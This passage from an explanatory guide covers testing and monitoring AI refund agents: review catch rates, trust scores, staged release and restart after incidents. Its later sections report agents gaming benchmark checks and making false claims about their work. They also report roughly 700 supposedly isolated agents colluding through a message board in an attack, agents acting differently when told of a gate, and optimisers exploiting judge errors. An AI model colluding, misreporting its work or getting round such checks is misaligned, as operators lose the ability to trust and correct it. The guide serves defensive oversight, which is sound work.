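- the model, prompt, tools and permissions the agent had at the time;
- when the first bad action happened, when somebody or something detected it, and when the agent actually stopped;
- every unfinished, queued or delegated action, and whether staff completed, reversed or cancelled it;
- which customers and companies the incident affected, and when the shop told them.

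The logs behind this record can fail without anyone noticing. When OpenAI split one of its services into smaller ones in November 2025, a wrong setting caused it to lose some audit records for its developer platform. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and there was no alarm for a drop in the number of records. OpenAI opened an incident only in February 2026, after customers reported the problem. The shop can catch this kind of failure by checking every day that the number of refunds in its log matches the number on the payment company's statement.

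Someone then has to decide whether the evidence justifies a restart. If the shop hasn't found the cause, the agent should return only with permissions limited enough that the same failure would be harmless, such as drafting refunds for staff to approve. If the shop has found and fixed the cause, it should replay the incident several times, try variations that the people who made the fix haven't seen, and run some ordinary refunds to check for new false alarms.

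Even then, the agent should restart at a lower authority level. After a fault that raised the error rate to 6%, one day of full review at level 2 would cost an extra $960. Staff would expect to find about 24 wrong refunds that day if the fault remained, and about eight if the rate had returned to 2%. An agent still at 6% would make 15 or fewer mistakes on only about 3% of days, so a count that low is good evidence that the fix worked. After an attack, a low count is much weaker evidence, and the replays matter more.

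There is little research on how long to keep watching a restarted agent. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems by topic, and only 14 focused on whether behaviour stays acceptable over time. The shop will have to set its own period, long enough to include the conditions in which the agent failed. If the fault appeared during a sale, a quiet week without problems is weak evidence that it has been fixed. The person who authorises the restart should also write down which results would stop the agent again, and name somebody else who can stop it without their approval.

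## Testing the whole arrangement

Each part of the arrangement can do reasonably well in its own test while the whole stops fewer than half of the agent's mistakes. At the refund shop, the triggers flag 75% of wrong refunds. If the reviewer recognises 60% of those, the two stages together stop

0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45

of the mistakes, or 3.6 of the day's eight. With a reviewer who catches only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's study, they stop 0.8 of the eight. These are the daily costs with 40 reviews:

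| Reviewer's catch rate | Mistakes stopped | Reviews plus remaining mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 | $320 |
| 60% | 3.6 | $512 |
| 13.6% | 0.8 | $735 |
| No review | 0 | $640 |

Improving the weaker stage first usually stops more mistakes. Raising the reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 70% would stop another 0.6 mistakes a day, while raising the triggers' catch rate by ten percentage points would stop another 0.48. To stop 90% of mistakes, both stages would need a catch rate of about 95%.

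The multiplication assumes that the reviewer does as well on the mistakes the triggers flag as on the planted cases used to measure the 60%. The shop can check the combined figure directly by inserting wrong refunds between the agent and the triggers. If it inserts 60 and the arrangement stops 27, the combined catch rate is 45%, with a plausible range of 33% to 58%.

The shop should also count mistakes at each stage. If 4.4 wrong refunds go out each day, the agent may have proposed eight, of which the checks stopped 45%, or 24, of which they stopped 82%. An agent that proposes 24 would do far more damage if a trigger failed. Of the 102 published evaluations reviewed in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), only 23 distinguish a blocked attempt from one that took effect.

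### From old logs to live refunds

The easiest test is a replay, which applies the new score and triggers to old records. For each refund, the software must use only what the shop knew at the time. If the score already includes a complaint that arrived a week later, the triggers will seem to have predicted the mistake.

A replay quickly shows whether a trigger would have flagged 200 refunds a day. It measures the catch rate much less reliably, because 30 days of audits contain only about six wrong refunds. If the new triggers flag five of the six, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to over 99%. The shop could add the mistakes that reviewers found, but the old triggers had already caught those.

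Using a language model to label more of the old records may not help. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) examined "premature commitments", in which an agent acts before the conditions for the action are met. They occurred in 60 of 540 simulated customer-service episodes run without checks. Model judges about as capable as GPT-4.1 accepted between nine and 11 of the 11 premature commitments that people had confirmed.

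Next, the shop can run the score and triggers on live refunds and record their decisions without acting on them. This shows whether the score and triggers work on current requests and respond in time. *LoMASA* (2026) describes a similar approach for a sales assistant that prepares price quotes. Its models also scored cases that fixed rules had already settled, so the developers could check the models' confidence on every decision.

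Staff then need to label a random sample of the refunds, including some that the triggers didn't flag. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a process in which a person and a model label each conversation separately. If they disagree, another reviewer sees both labels and decides. Labeling separately keeps the model from influencing the first person, but the process can still accept a wrong label if both chose it.

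Planted cases come third, because ordinary work contains too few mistakes for a quick comparison. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) explains that a check that only corrects wrong actions can't change more results than there were errors. A test of 100 refunds contains about two mistakes, so even a perfect check could change only two results. The usual paired test needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, to reach 5% significance. At a combined catch rate of 45%, the shop would need about 670 ordinary refunds to expect six corrections. With too few errors, a working check looks the same as one that never fired, so the shop should report both the number of errors and how often the check fired.

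The planted cases should include refunds the agent may issue, refunds that need approval and refunds it must refuse. Otherwise, an agent that refused everything would do well. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends reporting correct and mistaken refusals together and scoring the cases that need approval separately. It also recommends repeating a fixed set of safety tests and recording the versions of the agent and the evaluator, so that later comparisons are meaningful.

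Finally, the shop can release the arrangement in stages. It might start with a random 5% of refunds, or 20 a day, and check all of them for $80 a day. If the new arrangement let through errors at a rate of 6%, those errors would cost $96 a day at this stage, compared with $1,920 a day at full release. Over two weeks, the shop would expect about 17 wrong refunds at that rate, compared with five or six at 2%. It can then move to 25% and later 100%, with written conditions for going back.

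*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a notification system that follows a similar order. The system uses old logs to estimate how well each new policy would do, then uses those estimates to choose which policies to test live on a fraction of users. The new policy initially performed about as well as the old system, then outperformed it as it gathered its own data, so the first few days of a release may not be representative.

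### What a review changes

A log can make useful reviews look harmful because the triggers pick out the riskier refunds for review. With the reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes, 2.4 of the 40 flagged refunds still go out wrong each day (6%), compared with two of the 360 unflagged refunds (0.6%). Reviewed refunds are therefore about 11 times as likely to end up wrong, even though the reviews prevent 3.6 mistakes a day.

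Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, avoid this by choosing at random which actions get a review. Whenever the agent proposes an eligible action, the software records the situation and randomly either sends the action to review or runs it immediately. The agent then carries on, so a task with five eligible actions gives five random choices instead of one.

For an action in a given situation, the effect of a review is

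*b* = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)]

where *Y*(1) is the final result with a review at this point, *Y*(0) is the result without one, and E means the average. The effect depends on which later actions also get reviews. If the reviewer corrects an order number early on, for example, a second review may have nothing left to fix. An operator therefore can't add up the effects of single reviews to get the effect of a policy. Sawarni and colleagues estimate that separately, as the average result when every action of one kind gets a review minus the average result with no reviews at all.

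In simulated retail tasks from τ-bench, reviews were estimated to improve success for several kinds of order handling. On ToolSandbox, another set of simulated tasks, the effects varied with the agent and the capability it was using, and some reviews may have made the results worse. Whether a review is worthwhile can therefore depend on the kind of action.

The shop could try this on the 20 daily refunds without proof of purchase by letting a random ten through without review. About 15% of those would be wrong, compared with 6% of the ten checked by the reviewer who catches 60% of errors. The shop would need about 18 days to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Skipping the reviews would cost a net $32 a day, or about $580 in total, and staff would also have to check every result carefully afterwards. The shop shouldn't randomise reviews for actions such as deleting an account,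 where a single unreviewed mistake could cost more than the whole experiment.

### Whether the score predicts anything

To find out whether a trust score is useful, an operator can record the scores on one date, group later actions by those scores and compare the failure rates. Suppose a large retailer scores its refund agents at the end of March and audits 2,000 of their April refunds at random. These are invented results:

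| Score in March | Routine refunds wrong in April | Disputed refunds wrong in April | All refunds wrong in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9 of 900 (1%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 14 of 1,000 (1.4%) |
| Low | 4 of 400 (1%) | 30 of 600 (5%) | 34 of 1,000 (3.4%) |

In the last column, agents with low scores got more than twice as many refunds wrong because they handled more disputed refunds. Within each kind of refund, they did as well as the other agents, so the retailer could have made the same prediction from the type of task, without the score. SafetyDrift's results had the same weakness.

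The retailer must use random audits to count failures, because it may review high-scoring agents less often and so miss their mistakes. It must also count wrong refunds that a reviewer stopped. Otherwise, a low-scoring agent could look reliable because reviewers were correcting its work.

Triggers also need to be compared with random selection. Forty refunds chosen at random contain 0.8 mistakes on average, and 40 disputed refunds chosen at random contain two. The shop's triggers find six in 40, three times as many as choosing by refund type alone. *System Switch* (2026) made a similar comparison with random selection for models playing a computer game. Passing the least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model worked better than passing on random ones only when the first model's confidence was informative. Confidence was uninformative for two of the models, even though they were the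 most accurate of those without special training.

*Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) sorted 178 decisions in a simulated world into four groups by a score meant to detect doubtful choices. The agent disagreed with a built-in planning program on 17.8% of decisions in the lowest-scoring group, 22.2% and 31.8% in the middle two, and 45.5% in the highest. The steady rise is encouraging, but the example is small, and the paper notes that disagreeing with the program isn't the same as being wrong.

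No published study seems to have validated a trust score on deployed agents in this way. *ClawTrack* (2026) comes fairly close. It scores each step of an agent's work and reports that the average score strongly predicts whether the task succeeds. But it scores work on a benchmark, while a trust score has to predict an agent's future work from its past record. Other designs have even less evidence. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), for example, describes a detailed benchmark for its own control system but leaves the results to a future release.

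### Judging a policy by its own score

A test is circular if it judges a policy using the same score that drives the policy. Shihab and colleagues' measure of excess authority has this problem, because it depends on the readiness score that drives TRAP. A policy that always moved the agent straight to the level matching its readiness score would produce no excess authority by definition, even if the scores were random numbers.

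The choice of weights also affects which authority level an agent gets. With trust at 0.9, stability at 0.5 and risk at 0.6, TRAP's formula gives a readiness of 0.48, which matches level 2. Raising the weight on risk from 0.2 to 0.5 would lower readiness to 0.30, which matches level 1. Nobody has tested the risk weight against actual harm, so it is unclear whether level 2 gives the agent the right authority or too much. Shihab and colleagues say they were studying the policy, not the readiness formula.

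The shop can avoid the problem by judging its policy on something the policy doesn't use, such as money lost on refunds in a separate set of random audits. If the ordinary audits already feed the trust score, the shop needs to keep some of their results out of the score.

A similar problem arises when the people who build a system also write its test. *AgentTrust* (2026) calls this self-refereeing. Its developers took the rules they had written for made-up test domains out of the production system, added 630 scenarios in areas their first benchmark left out, and published everything so that others could check it. These steps help, but the developers still assigned the labels themselves. At the shop, someone other than the person who wrote the triggers should choose the planted cases.

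A test that changes only one part is also easier to interpret. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes an experiment that keeps the agent and its tools the same and changes only the evaluator that decides whether work may continue. One evaluator reads the agent's transcript, and the other checks the state of the world. Any difference in the results must come from what the evaluator can see.

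### Recorded passes that don't hold up

An operator may want to use benchmark results as the starting evidence for a trust score, but many recorded passes are weak evidence. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, applied four checks to passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks:

- running the benchmark's own grader again on the saved work still gives a pass;
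- the values in the answer can be traced to something the agent computed or was legitimately given;
- the agent's final message makes no serious false claim about the work;
- the result stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail) over five repeated runs.

Of 84 recorded passes by five models, only 19 (22.6%) cleared all four checks. Claude Opus 5 had the best result, with eight of its 20 passes clearing them, while Gemini 3.6 Flash had one of 13. These samples are too small to rank the models. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) cleared the checks.

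The reasons differed between the benchmarks. On the first, GPT-5.6 Sol had 12 of its 18 passes rejected because the answer couldn't be traced to real work. On Terminal-Bench, the most common problem was instability, with 68 of the 180 passes changing band over the five runs. The recorded pass was usually better than the repeats, as you would expect if some of the passes were lucky.

A pass that fails a check isn't necessarily wrong. An unstable agent may have solved the task properly once, and Sediqin and colleagues counted tasks as failures when they couldn't rerun the grader. Leaving those tasks out raises the first figure only to 25.7%. Most rejections also didn't depend on a model's opinion, since the grader and the repeated runs alone cut the 84 passes to 34.

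Sediqin and colleagues tested the tracing check by planting correct answers in runs that had passed it. The check flagged 36 of 38 when nothing in the run explained where the answer came from, but only two of 45 when the agent's code wrote the answer out. An agent could therefore defeat it by putting an invented number through a short program. The repeated runs were also unreliable evidence on their own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unstable on 25% of 87 tasks in one set of runs, and on 46% of 50 tasks drawn from the same 87 in another.

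The shop can run similar checks on a sample of refunds it recorded as successes. Staff can recalculate the amount, check whether the agent read the order and sent the email it claimed to send, and give it the same request again in a test copy of the system.

### Copies that fail together

Running many copies of an agent produces a lot of evidence quickly, but the copies may not be independent. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an extreme example. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on their message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

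Hundreds of agents switched to the attack after others shared a method that worked, so these weren't 700 separate decisions. The figures also don't give a general rate of misbehaviour, because the 1,200 were only those that used the board, out of tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But they show how badly an operator could go wrong by assuming that if one copy misbehaves, the others will carry on as normal.

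Even a weak connection between results reduces how much they are worth. If every pair of results has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* results provide about as much evidence as

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. Suppose ten copies of the refund agent each pass 30 audits. With a correlation of only 0.01, the 300 audits count as about 75, which is enough to show a failure rate below roughly 4%, not 1%. The shop should also set its daily refund ceiling for all the copies together, because a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest.

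Checkers can fail together too. Three independent checkers that each miss 10% of mistakes will all miss the same mistake only once in 1,000 times, but three copies with the same blind spot may all miss it one time in ten. A checker may also favour an agent built on a related model. In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 rated agents higher on a seven-point scale than GPT-5.5 did, and the difference was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents. This bias didn't change the ranking of the agents, so it matters less for choosing between them than for deciding whether one has reached a fixed score.

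### Tests that change behaviour

An agent may behave differently when it knows about a check. In *agent-risk* (2026), when agents were told about a gate that could stop their work, a larger share of runs ended early than a replay of old logs had predicted for the same tasks and random seeds. When the gate was present but not mentioned in the prompt, the results were compatible with the replay. The shop should therefore test the refund agent with the same prompt it will use at work, including anything the prompt says about reviews.

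The agents in this experiment were told about the check, so it doesn't show how often agents recognise a hidden test. The shop can look for signs of that by comparing planted cases with similar real ones. If the agent refuses 95% of planted forged receipts but only 70% of the real forgeries that later come to light, the 95% overstates how often it refuses real ones, perhaps because it recognises the tests or because the planted forgeries are easier to spot.

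A score can also lose its value when people or software try to raise it. Suppose the shop tries 50 versions of the agent's prompt on the same 100 test refunds, and every version has a true error rate of 2%. Each has a 13% chance of making no mistakes (0.98^100), so on average six or seven will get a perfect score by luck. The shop would choose one of these and expect fewer errors than the 2% it will get.

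Automatic optimisation makes this worse, because the software can also exploit the evaluator's mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that even occasional errors become a problem when the evaluator makes the final decision on thousands of attempts, since the optimiser will find those errors and build on them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a similar risk for an agent that keeps revising its paper to score better with a judge from the same model family. The judge may rate the paper higher without the research improving.

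*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* recommends treating the model's verdict as advice and letting fixed checks decide. At the shop, a model could help choose between prompts, but a new prompt would still have to pass a set of test refunds that nobody had used to develop it. The shop should replace that set regularly, because each rejection reveals a little about what the test rewards.
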